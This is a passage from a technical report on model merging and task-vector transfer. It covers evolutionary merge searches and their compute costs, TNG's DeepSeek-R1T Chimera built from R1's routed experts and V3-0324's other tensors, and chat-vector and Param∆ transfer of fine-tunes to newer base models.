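| shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 18.4 | 38.8 |
| Abel-7B-002 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Merge after the search | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Swallow 70B, a Japanese model | 13.6 | 45.2 |

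Most of the other models improve a lot, probably because the examples show them which language and format to use, while the merge scores about the same as before. Its lead over the best donor falls from 22 points to 11, and its lead over Swallow, a model ten times its size, falls from 38 points to 5.

Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. The researchers fine-tuned each donor on the 1,069 problems they had used for the search, and WizardMath rose from 18.4 to 43.2. A thousand school problems more likely taught the model to answer in Japanese than taught it much mathematics, since it already solves 83% of them in English.

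The team built one of its 13B models by chaining layers from the two donors instead of averaging their weights. It then looked at problems that this model solved and the mathematics donor did not. In some cases the donor had reasoned correctly but in English. In others it had reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the question or made a mistake along the way. A better prompt might get the donor to answer in Japanese, but understanding Japanese well is a skill, which the Japanese donor supplied.

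Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) tested in *MERGE³* whether such searches merely fit a model to the format of the test. When they ran a search that merged an Italian fine-tune with itself, without a mathematics donor, the merged model's score on Italian mathematics problems fell. But merging mathematics models with fine-tunes for other languages beat the donors by 10 to 20 points.

The joint skill is therefore real, but it consists mostly of making the donors' mathematics available in Japanese. There is little evidence that the merge is better at mathematics itself. This may not matter to someone who wants a small model that explains its working in Japanese, though translating the problems into English and giving them to WizardMath might have scored higher on this test. Akiba and colleagues report that comparison for only one question, which requires knowing that the festival of Setsubun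 falls on the day before the traditional start of spring. WizardMath got it wrong even in English, and the merge got it right. The question needs knowledge from both donors, but school mathematics problems seldom depend on Japanese customs.

### What the search cost

Sakana AI's search tested 1,000 merged models on 1,069 problems each, which required more than a million answers. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that this took 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 100 million tokens takes only slightly more.

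They also estimate that the search would take 62 days on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, based on a 12-hour run that scored eight merges on 1,000 problems each. At 50 cents an hour, a guess at the rental price, that would cost about $740. The search could probably be faster than they estimate. The 12-hour run took 5.4 seconds per answer, roughly what one would expect if the card answered one question at a time, and software that handles many questions at once is much faster.

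Even so, Stability AI's Japanese pretraining took about a thousand times as much computing as Sakana AI's search. The search took a lot of computing only in comparison with ordinary merging or with fine-tuning on a small dataset. If each of the 1,069 problems comes to 500 tokens with its solution, fine-tuning on them for three passes takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or three minutes on an H100. The search used some 60 times as much. The model it produced scored 52.0, compared with 43.2 for the best fine-tuned model. The search also avoided a side effect of fine-tuning, which lowered WizardMath's general Japanese score from 60.1 to 55.9.

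A search also needs an automatic way to score the skill, which is easy when the answer is a number. If Sakana AI had wanted a model that writes good letters in Japanese, someone would have had to judge a million letters or pay to run another model as the judge.

### Cheaper searches

MERGE³, the method of Mencattini and colleagues, tries 175 merges instead of 1,000 and gives each only 20 to 100 problems. Such short tests are noisy. With 20 problems, a merge that would solve 45% of the full set has a standard error of 11 points. To get more out of each answer, the team used item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT. It describes each problem by a difficulty β and a list α of the abilities it calls for, and each model by a list γ of the abilities it has:

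probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · γ + β)).

The team worked out α and β from the published answers of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so Hugging Face's spending on tests also helped pay for this method. Each donor then answers the full set of problems once, which gives its γ. MERGE³ assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its donors' abilities. It estimates the weights from the few problems the merge has answered, then uses the formula to predict the merge's results on the rest. Suppose a merge solves 45 of 100 problems and the formula predicts 40% on the other 900. Its estimated score is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 40% = 40.5%.

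The assumption can't be exactly right, because donors interfere with each other, as the team acknowledges. In tests on six existing merges, though, it gave more accurate estimates than the small sample alone. The results for Japanese mathematics were:

| Search | Merges tried | Problems per merge | Estimated time on one RTX 4090 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
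| MERGE³ | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| MERGE³ | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The team says that MERGE³ cuts computing fifty-fold "while preserving performance", but this overstates the result, since performance fell by 7 to 15 points. The team also used Arithmo2 instead of WizardMath as one of the donors, but this probably matters little, since Sakana AI's own merge with Arithmo2 did as well as its original. With 100 problems per merge, MERGE³ takes about as much computing as fine-tuning a donor on the 1,069 translated problems, and it probably does no better on Japanese mathematics, although the two were tested on different problems.

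Going from 100 problems to 20 only halves the time, presumably because making and loading each merge takes a few minutes regardless of test length, so cutting the test further would save little time. Short tests can still be enough for easier targets. Using 20 questions per language, the team merged Italian, German and Dutch fine-tunes with Mistral 7B. On school science questions, the result beat each of the four models in that model's own language, by 4 points in English to 19 in Dutch.

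The software for these searches is free. The same group wrote *Mergenetic* (2025), a library that runs them on a single consumer GPU, and MergeKit has its own version of evolutionary merging. The user needs a GPU, a scored test and about a day.

Jiang and colleagues designed EvoGM to make better use of each evaluation. It trains a small neural network on the settings tried so far to turn low-scoring settings into high-scoring ones. After each round, the best merges replace the original donors. With its ten Qwen fine-tunes, EvoGM beat Sakana AI's search algorithm on seven of eight benchmarks. The largest gains were about 9 points, on school mathematics and on problems about graphs, while the gains on two other benchmarks were less than a point.

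*AUTOMERGE* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the models into blocks and searches for a merging method and settings for each block separately, using earlier scores to predict which combination to try next. Lu and colleagues report results 28% better than with one set of settings for the whole model. Akiba and colleagues had tried separate settings for groups of layers and seen no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data. The difference in results may also come from the models, because Lu and colleagues included image classifiers and a driving system, whose parts are less alike than the layers of a language model.

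Lu and colleagues also compared their search with fine-tuning one model for all the tasks, and found that merging took 62% less time and 64% less computing. A thorough search can therefore take more than a third of the time and computing needed for the training it replaces. These percentages leave out the cost of training data, which fine-tuning needs for every task and merging needs only to score the candidates.

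## DeepSeek-R1T Chimera: merging models that cost millions to train

The merged language models described so far had at most 13 billion weights, few enough to run on one or two GPUs. In late April 2025, TNG Technology Consulting, a German software company, merged two models with 671 billion weights each. Both came from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, which makes it good at mathematics but slow. DeepSeek-V3-0324 answers more directly. TNG wanted a model with R1's ability but shorter answers. It named the merge DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, or R1T.

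According to TNG's *Release of DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* (2025), the model appears to be "as smart as R1 but much faster, using 40% fewer output tokens". Later tests suggest it is somewhat worse than R1 at mathematics.

### Which weights came from which parent

V3-0324 and R1 are both mixture-of-experts models. In 58 of their 61 layers, most of the weights belong to 256 blocks called *routed experts*. A small component called the router picks eight of the 256 for each token. Every token also passes through a shared expert and through the attention blocks, which relate it to the text before it. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights.

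Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, describe how TNG combined the two. The models' files store the weights in 91,991 tables of numbers, or tensors. The user lists the tensors to merge and sets a threshold δ. If a tensor is on the list and the two versions of it differ by more than δ (as a root-mean-square difference), then

merged tensor = λ₁ × V3-0324's tensor + λ₂ × R1's tensor,

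where the coefficients add up to 1. Otherwise the merge keeps V3-0324's tensor.

The team used the threshold to find out where R1's reasoning ability lay. They mixed the models in equal parts and gradually raised δ, so that more tensors reverted to V3-0324's version. Most of the shared experts dropped out first, followed by the attention blocks, until only the most divergent routed experts remained in the mix. Answers kept getting shorter, but scores held steady until the threshold began to exclude many of the routed experts too. The team inferred that R1's reasoning depends mainly on its routed experts and that V3-0324's other parts can work with them.

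R1T takes all its routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. A user called chuhac worked this out by comparing the published weights in *Questions on how routed experts are merged*, and TNG confirmed it. Each tensor comes whole from one parent, so TNG built R1T by copying tensors, without averaging any.

Klagges and colleagues write that R1T inherits "only the routed expert tensors of R1", which makes R1's contribution sound small. Their own figures show how large it is. If E is the number of weights in the routed experts and S the number in everything else, then

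E + S = 671 billion, and (8 / 256) × E + S = 37 billion.

This gives about 654 billion for E and 17 billion for S. About 97% of R1T's weights therefore come from R1, so it is not very surprising that most of R1's ability survived. V3-0324's share is small, but every token passes through all of it, so it makes up nearly half of the weights used to process each token. Replacing those weights was enough to shorten the reasoning considerably.

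TNG released a second merge, R1T2, in early July 2025. It adds a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1. The model card, *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, describes the construction only as "relatively fine-granular direct brain edits", so anyone who wants to know how much each parent contributed has to compare the weights, as chuhac did for R1T.

### Why the parents fit together

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and made both R1 and V3-0324 by training it further. According to a commenter in chuhac's discussion, R1-0528 also derives from the original V3. All three parents therefore share a recent common ancestor, which is what usually makes models compatible for merging.

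Merging mixture-of-experts models also depends on shared ancestry for routing. V3-0324's router has learned which of the 256 experts to use for which tokens. Each expert in R1 descends from the expert with the same number in V3, so the router's choices still suit R1's experts. If the experts came from an independently trained model, the router would send tokens to experts that had learned unrelated things.

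Klagges and colleagues were surprised that none of the mixtures they tried was broken. They take this as evidence that DeepSeek's models lie in one valley of the loss landscape. The evidence is indirect, since they ran benchmarks and did not measure a loss barrier, but a high barrier would probably have caused bad scores. Success had been uncertain because earlier researchers had merged models of 14 and 32 billion weights and found it hard to shorten the answers much without damaging the reasoning.

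### Behaviour that switches on at a threshold

As the team increased R1's share of the mixture, test scores changed gradually, but the format of the answers changed abruptly. R1 learned to put its reasoning between two markers, which V3-0324 doesn't use. The team began each merged model's answers with the opening marker and counted how often the model produced the closing one. Merges with at least 50.4% of R1 usually produced it, while those with less generally did not. Answers also became much longer around the halfway point, though less so when the team mixed only the routed experts.

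The cause may be the way language models select tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score and usually picks one of the highest. If the marker's score rises smoothly with R1's share and passes the other tokens' scores near 50%, the output switches abruptly without any abrupt change inside the model. Klagges and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Two merges with nearly identical settings can behave differently, so someone who has tested one can't assume that similar ones behave the same way. This would matter a good deal if refusals of harmful requests also had a threshold, but the team looked only at reasoning format and answer length. The little evidence on refusals suggests a more gradual change. TNG's model card cites SpeechMap, a project that tests how willing models are to discuss controversial subjects, which found R1T2 much more reserved than R1T but less so than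 R1-0528.

### Scores and answer lengths

At R1T's launch, TNG scored models by averaging two tests: the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that another language model marks. According to a description of TNG's chart that Kellogg (2025) posted in *Bluesky Thread*, R1T scored about 87, R1 about 85 and V3 about 75. For R1T2, TNG replaced MT-Bench with harder tests:

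| | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 70.0 | 87.5 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 44.9 | 52.0 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Rough answer length (R1 = 100) | 40 | 100 | 180 | 60 | 80 |

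The lengths are approximate. V3's comes from the launch chart, where R1T is also nearer 70 than 60. Those for R1T2 and R1-0528 follow from TNG's statements that R1T2 is about 20% faster than R1 and that R1-0528 uses 2.2 times as many tokens as R1T2 on the programming test. All these models are the same size and take about the same time per token, so "faster" here means that the output is shorter. Most of the parents' scores are published figures that TNG did not reproduce, so differences of a few points may come from the test settings.

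R1T matches R1 in science and is slightly behind in programming. In mathematics it trails by 5 points on one test and 12 on the other, or between one and four problems out of 30. TNG acknowledges that the gap between R1T and R1 is larger in the new tests than in the results it first published. Users get answers 30 to 40% shorter than R1's, with some loss in hard mathematics.

R1T2 equals or beats R1 on all four tests with somewhat shorter answers. But the new parent, R1-0528, beats R1T2 on all four by between 3 and 17.5 points, so the improvement over R1 probably comes from R1-0528. R1T2 did better than its best parent on a test by the company Vectara, making things up 5.5% of the time compared with 7.7%. This could be a real gain, but it is the only one in seven tests. On the other two, creative writing and computer-science questions, R1T2 was no better than its best parent.

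Unlike the models Sakana AI merged, DeepSeek's models have largely the same skills to different degrees, so TNG's merges mostly offer new compromises between ability and answer length. Training can also produce such compromises. Klagges and colleagues cite a comparison by the developers of the Kimi models, which found that fine-tuning with a penalty for long answers saved more tokens than merging.

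### What DeepSeek spent and what TNG spent

DeepSeek published the cost of training V3 in a technical report in December 2024, and the cost of training R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. Both figures assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, remaining training | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
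| R1, starting from V3's pretrained weights | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| V3-0324 and R1-0528 | unpublished | unpublished |
| Building R1T | none | under an hour of processor time |

DeepSeek says the V3 figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Neither figure includes salaries, and R1's excludes the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. DeepSeek therefore spent more than these figures show, probably much more.

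The last row comes from TNG (2025), which says that building R1T took "less than one hour of CPU time". V3's weights were free to download, so TNG would not have had to pay for pretraining even if it had fine-tuned instead. Merging therefore saved it much less than $6 million. The fair comparison is with training R1 further to give shorter answers. R1's whole post-training cost about $290,000 in GPU time, and a run that only shortened its answers would presumably have cost less. It would also have needed people who can run reinforcement learning on a model of this size, whom few companies employ.

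TNG also had to download the two parent models. At one byte per weight, they total about 1.3 terabytes, which takes 30 hours at 100 megabits a second. Testing a merge requires a machine that can run it, and TNG used two servers, one with eight H100s and one with eight of AMD's MI325X GPUs.

Testing also took much longer than merging. In *Any plans to release an updated version based on DeepSeek-V3-0526 + R1*, a discussion the user Lissanro had opened, somebody later asked TNG to merge the new R1. TNG replied that a colleague had already built a first merge with R1-0528 that evening. About four weeks later, after trying other variants, the company offered users a test version. Renting all 16 GPUs for four weeks at $3 an hour each would cost about $32,000, or a ninth of the published figure for R1.

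Serving the merge to the public costs far more than either. In the same discussion, TNG reported that Chutes, a service that hosts open models, was running R1T on 176 Nvidia H200 GPUs and processing 4.7 billion tokens a day. At $3 per GPU per hour, that costs about $12,700 a day, so 23 days of hosting cost as much as R1's post-training. With this much traffic, shorter answers can save a host thousands of dollars a day.

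Hobbyists can make such merges without this equipment. R1T only copies tensors, so a commenter in chuhac's discussion could write a script that builds a similar model directly from *quantised copies* of R1 and V3, which store the same weights at lower precision and take up much less space. The script appeared to work, though the commenter wasn't sure every detail was right.

### A donor pool with one main supplier

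The Mistral merges drew on the work of many makers, and small models to merge are still easy to find. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) uses 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. By contrast, all three of R1T2's parents came from DeepSeek.

By the end of May 2025, DeepSeek had released six models with V3's architecture, according to Klagges and colleagues. These were V3, R1, an experimental forerunner called R1-Zero, V3-0324, a model for formal mathematical proofs, and R1-0528. A few other companies have fine-tuned the models. Microsoft, for example, made MAI-DS-R1, and Perplexity made R1 1776 to remove Chinese political censorship. But few organisations can afford to train models of this size, and most of those organisations have models of their own.

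TNG could therefore make a better merge only when DeepSeek published a better parent. When Lissanro asked about V3-0526, which was only a rumour, TNG answered that it would create new variations if DeepSeek released something whose technical parameters were "within range". DeepSeek released R1-0528 instead, and R1T2 followed five weeks later. If DeepSeek had kept R1-0528 private, TNG would have had no comparable substitute, whereas people merging Mistral models had plenty of other donors when one disappeared.

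Other laboratories have since copied DeepSeek's architecture, but this does not add to the models that can be merged with DeepSeek's. Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that Mistral 3 Large adopted the V3 architecture and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, resembles it. Kimi's weights have different shapes from V3's, and both laboratories pretrained their own models, so the experts have no common ancestor with DeepSeek's.

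TNG also relied on others for safety guidance. In the model card, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera*, TNG asks users to follow the guidelines that Microsoft wrote for MAI-DS-R1, a different model with its own safety training. Microsoft's tests of that model can't establish how a merge of other models behaves, so somebody would have to test the merge itself. For R1T2, TNG advised users in the EU to check whether they complied with the AI Act, or to stop using the model there after 1 August 2025.

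### Large merges after R1T2

The Chimera models stayed popular for some months. According to TNG, in October 2025 they together processed more than 10 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models. In November TNG released TNG-R1T-Chimera, an experimental model for storytelling, which OpenRouter (2025) describes as derived from the original R1T. The new model was available only through Chutes and OpenRouter.

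That is the newest Chimera on TNG's *AI Research* page, which listed no merges from 2026 as of August that year. In a discussion with users, TNG mentioned a newer experimental model called The Artist, but did not say there whether it was a merge. It has 1.3 trillion weights, about twice as many as R1T. It is unclear whether other companies have merged models of this size in 2026.

The practice may have slowed partly because laboratories that can afford to train have a more expensive alternative. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, combines the skills of several specialist models, but DeepSeek trained it on data from the specialists and then ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, according to the technical report that Willison (2025) quotes. V3.2 also has a new attention mechanism, which makes it harder to merge with R1.

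R1T has become hard to use. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) records that no provider has served it there since 18 February 2026. Its weights are still free to download, but running them at full precision takes a server with several large GPUs. In the discussion with TNG, users who preferred R1T to its successors, and even to DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro, complained that they could no longer find a host for it.

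## Param∆ and chat vectors: carrying a fine-tune over to a newer base model

Developers keep replacing their base models. Fine-tunes of the old model stay on Hugging Face, but their makers may never repeat the work for the new one. Someone who has switched to the new model can still use an old fine-tune if its task vector works on that model. Sometimes it does, depending mostly on how the developer made the new model.

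### Chat vectors

In 2023, Meta offered Llama 2 in two versions, a base model and a chat model that it had fine-tuned on example answers and human ratings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, wanted a chatbot in Traditional Chinese without repeating Meta's chat training. They continued pretraining the base model with 13 billion weights on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Then they added the difference between Meta's two models, which they call the *chat vector*:

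Chinese chat model = Chinese base + (Llama 2 chat − Llama 2 base).

The chat vector is an ordinary task vector. The new step was adding it to a model whose weights had diverged from Llama 2's during the extra pretraining.

The team had GPT-4 score answers to 80 translated questions, with each answer marked out of 10. The Chinese base with the chat vector averaged 7.0, compared with 6.1 for the same base fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples. Combining the fine-tuning with the chat vector raised the score to 7.4. The chat vector also carried over some of Meta's safety training. On prompts about insults, 66% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 13.5% for the model with the chat vector.

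Chat vectors from other people's fine-tunes of Llama 2 worked about equally well. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.1 with Meta's own vector added, compared with 4.2 for a Korean model fine-tuned in the usual way.

The main side effect was that models switched to English. When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to another Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of its answers to a set of safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed the language but reduced the score for general answers from 7.1 to 4.6. Fine-tuning that model in Chinese first and then adding half the vector avoided both problems, but it required the training that the method was supposed to save.

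A changed vocabulary is another difficulty. Breeze, a Traditional Chinese descendant of Mistral 7B, has a different number of tokens, so the layers that read and write tokens differ in size from Mistral's. The team left those layers out and added half of the chat vector from Mistral's Instruct model to the rest. The resulting model still scored slightly higher than Breeze's own chat version.

### Param∆

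Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, applied the same arithmetic to successive releases of a base model. The team, all at Meta, proposed it as a way to skip post-training when a new base comes out:

new post-trained model = new base + (old post-trained model − old base).

The main Param∆ experiment added the task vector of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3, to the base version of Llama 3.1. The table gives averages over the 11 tests that have reported results for all four models, and it shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, separately.

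| | Average, 8B | Average, 70B | MATH, 8B | MATH, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.8 | 76.1 | 27.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 34.8 | 42.4 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 task vector | 59.8 | 75.7 | 28.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66.1 | 80.3 | 49.7 | 66.2 |

Cao and colleagues report that the 70B model reaches about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. The same calculation gives about 90% for the 8B model. These percentages overstate the method's benefit here, because the unmodified Llama 3 Instruct 70B also reaches 95%. On these tests, carrying the post-training over to the new base gained one point at 8B and nothing at 70B. It may still be worth doing for other reasons, such as Llama 3.1's ability to take in much longer texts than Llama 3, which short test questions don't measure.

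A better measure of the transfer is the share of the improvement from base to official model that it reproduces, which is 80% at 8B and 88% at 70B. Part of that improvement is only learning to answer in the expected form. The 70B base scored 1.3% on school mathematics while the much smaller 8B base scored 50%, so the 70B's low score was probably due to the form of its answers rather than weak mathematics.

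Most of the remaining gap comes from skills that Meta taught Llama 3.1 Instruct but not its predecessor, so the old task vector can't supply them. The gap is largest on MATH and, for the 8B model, on API-Bank, a test of using software tools, where the merged model scored 51.9 against the official model's 82.1.

The team also tried a medical fine-tune of Llama 3 from outside Meta, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. It averaged 93.0 on six medical subjects, compared with 77.5 for Llama 3 Instruct. After the move to Llama 3.1, it averaged 89.8, so it kept about four-fifths of its lead. But its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 52.3 to 75.4, and most other general scores rose by a few points or less.

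A single merge can combine task vectors from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Half of the Llama 3 medical vector plus half of the official Llama 3.1 vector scored 82.3 on IFEval, but only 84.1 on the medical subjects. This looks like the usual compromise between donor models.

In another experiment, the team continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document that wasn't in its training data, then added the task vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The resulting model answered 77% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the official Instruct model got none right. General scores mostly stayed close to the official model's, though the 8B version lost 9 points on programming and 11 on calling software functions.

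### Transfer in both directions

Old bases can also benefit from new fine-tunes. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the task vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B to the older Llama 3 base. The base's MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7, above the 28.8 of Llama 3 Instruct. When two releases are this close, fine-tunes of the new one can also serve as donors for the old one, so people who depend on the old base can use much of its developer's later post-training.

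Their test with three languages is closer to what small developers need. They fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct 8B on about 15,000 examples in each language, then added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The figures are accuracies on multiple-choice exam questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

| | Turkish | Malagasy | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 30.8 | 23.1 | 23.3 |
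| Llama 3 Instruct, fine-tuned | 43.2 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.7 | 27.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + task vector | 43.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

The Turkish fine-tune kept its full value. In Malagasy, the transferred version did slightly better than the original, but none of the scores is far above guessing. The Sinhala fine-tune was redundant because Meta's new model was already better in Sinhala than the old fine-tune, and adding the task vector didn't help. A donor can lose its value even when its task vector fits the new base well.

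### Where transfer failed

To find out how far apart two bases can be, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of its pretraining. The main phase took 929,000 steps, mostly on web text. A final phase of 12,000 steps used better text and more mathematics and science. The team fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each task vector to the other checkpoints. These are the GSM8K results for the last checkpoint:

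| Task vector added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From about one-third of the way through the main phase | 19.6 |
| From about two-thirds of the way through the main phase | 17.3 |
| From the end of the main phase | 70.3 |
| From halfway through the final phase | 77.1 |
| Its own, from ordinary fine-tuning | 75.5 |

All five checkpoints come from one training run, but the two oldest vectors did severe damage. As with Qwen's models for code and mathematics, too much training separated the model the vector came from and the model it was added to. The number of steps is a poor measure of that separation. The vector from the end of the main phase was only 12,000 steps old but gave less than half the gain of ordinary fine-tuning. The final phase had changed the model a great deal, raising its score before fine-tuning from 24.4 to 65.5.

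Some skills also seem to transfer between more distant checkpoints than others. The team added the complete post-training of the finished OLMo 2 to the checkpoint from the end of the main phase. The IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the official model's 75.6, but the school mathematics score reached only 40.2, compared with the official model's 85.3. Following instructions may depend less on the base model than solving problems does, so a chat fine-tune might stay useful for longer than a mathematics fine-tune of the same age.

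Even the vectors that failed were useful as a starting point for more training. Adding the second-oldest vector to the last checkpoint and then fine-tuning gave a score of 78.7, compared with 75.5 for fine-tuning alone. However, the vector came from training on the same examples, so the model had in effect trained on them twice, and longer ordinary fine-tuning might have done as well.

### Why shared training matters

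A task vector helps a new base model only if the weights in each position still have roughly the same function as in the old one. Continued training mostly preserves this match, but pretraining from scratch puts the functions in different positions, as with the shuffled units described earlier.

The three-weight model from the beginning shows the difference. Donor A's task vector for programming was +0.4, 0 and −0.2. Suppose the developer releases an *incremental update*, which continues training the old weights, and later a model from a *fresh pretraining run*, which starts from random weights. In the fresh run, the old first weight's job happens to move to the third weight, the second's to the first, and the third's to the second.

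| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Incremental update | 1.1 | −2.1 | 0.5 |
| Incremental update + A's task vector | 1.5 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Fresh pretraining run | −1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Fresh run + A's task vector | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fresh run + A's task vector, reordered | −1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The task vector changes the right weights by the right amounts on the updated base, but on the fresh one it raises a weight that should stay the same and lowers one that should rise. Reordering the task vector to match the fresh base fixes this in the toy model, but only because the fresh run learned the same three jobs. Two real models divide up the work somewhat differently, so no reordering fits exactly. If the new model has a different architecture, the task vector has the wrong shape and can't be added at all.

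For models of the same shape, the effect of distance has a simple upper bound. Let τ be the task vector, δ the difference between the new and old base weights, and K the steepest curvature of the loss surface in the region that τ and δ span. The change in loss from adding τ to the new base differs from the change on the old base by at most

K × length of τ × length of δ.

After a small update, δ is short, so the donor must have almost the same effect as before. For independently trained models, δ is long and the bound is too loose to rule out even a total loss of the skill. A heavier fine-tune also has a longer τ, which weakens the guarantee. But a long τ doesn't always prevent transfer, since Meta's complete post-training transferred well from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

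That success suggests that Meta made Llama 3.1 8B and 70B by continuing to train Llama 3. Cao and colleagues also found that the official task vectors of the two versions point in noticeably similar directions, which is another sign of this. They attribute the similarity to shared post-training data, but shared data would hardly produce similar vectors if weights in the same position had different functions in the two versions.

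### Aligning models that have no common ancestor

Rearranging a model's units can reduce the barrier between independently trained models, and the same idea can help move task vectors between them. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, developed a method called TransFusion that needs neither data nor training:

1. It compares the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention block) in the two base models, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of units inside a head, and pairs the most similar ones.
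2. It matches the units within each pair of heads, and those in the other layers, by the similarity of their weights.
3. It applies the resulting order to the task vector and adds that to the new base.

The team tested it on two versions of CLIP with the same architecture but separate pretraining. Adding a task vector without reordering lowered accuracy on all four image tasks, by as much as 22 points for house numbers. Adding it after reordering raised accuracy on all four, by 0.2 to 5 points. On three of the tasks, the original fine-tunes scored above 95%, while the new base started between 43% and 49%. TransFusion therefore recovered at most about a tenth of the possible improvement. However, the reordering takes little compute and depends only on the two bases, so it can be calculated once and reused for every donor in the pool.

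Methods from 2026 recover more but need examples of the task. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes THESEUS, which runs both base models on the same examples and records the signals entering and leaving each layer. For each layer, it finds the rotations that best align one model's signals with the other's and applies them to the task vector. The rotations can also map between layers of different widths.

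The team compared several methods on CLIP models that shared an architecture but were pretrained separately. The new base averaged 60.3% on eight image tasks before fine-tuning and 92.3% after. Plain addition reached 60.6% and TransFusion 61.5%. THESEUS reached 71.4% with one example per class, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning, and 75.5% with 20, about half. Plain addition did no harm this time, probably because the researchers tuned the coefficient, which the earlier experiment had fixed at 1.

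*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) presents a related method, BiCo, which also uses gradients and therefore needs labelled examples. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ARIADNE, which works from the model's internal signals instead of moving the task vector. It measures how fine-tuning changed the signals inside the old model, rotates those changes to fit the new model, and calculates weight changes that would produce them. This calculation is a form of linear regression, so it has an exact solution and requires no training.

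The researchers moved fine-tunes from a smaller CLIP-style image model to a larger one with more and wider layers, using ten batches of examples per task:

| | Average on eight tasks (%) | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| New base, unchanged | 73.9 | none |
| THESEUS | 75.6 | 32 minutes |
| BiCo | 77.1 | 33 minutes |
| ARIADNE | 84.5 | 53 seconds |
| ARIADNE with gradients | 86.5 | 80 seconds |
| New base, fine-tuned | 94.6 | not given |

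ARIADNE recovers half of what fine-tuning achieves, or about 60% with gradients. House-number recognition improved by 23 points, but scene recognition barely improved and car-model recognition did not improve at all. The comparison may understate the performance of THESEUS, which gained 1.7 points here but 6.6 on a similar transfer in its own paper.

Anyone with labelled examples could simply train on them, so an old donor is useful only for what it adds to that training. In an experiment with THESEUS, researchers moved task vectors from the language model T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, froze the result, and trained only a simple classifier on top. With 20 batches of examples, the transferred vectors raised average accuracy on five language tasks from 57.9% to 79.9%, but with 100 batches, only from 81.9% to 85.8%. This suggests that old donors are most useful to people with little data.

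### How long a donor lasts

How long a donor stays useful depends on how much each new release differs from the last. Suppose a base model with 8 billion weights has 100 useful donors. The maker of each donor spent $5,000 on data, checking and failed runs, and $10 on GPU time for the final run, as with the small fine-tune described at the beginning.

If the developer publishes an incremental update, anyone can carry a donor over to it by downloading the donor and the two bases and doing the arithmetic on their weights. The medical model kept four-fifths of its lead. If donors keep the same share of their effect, the pool loses about a fifth of its value and nobody has to train anything.

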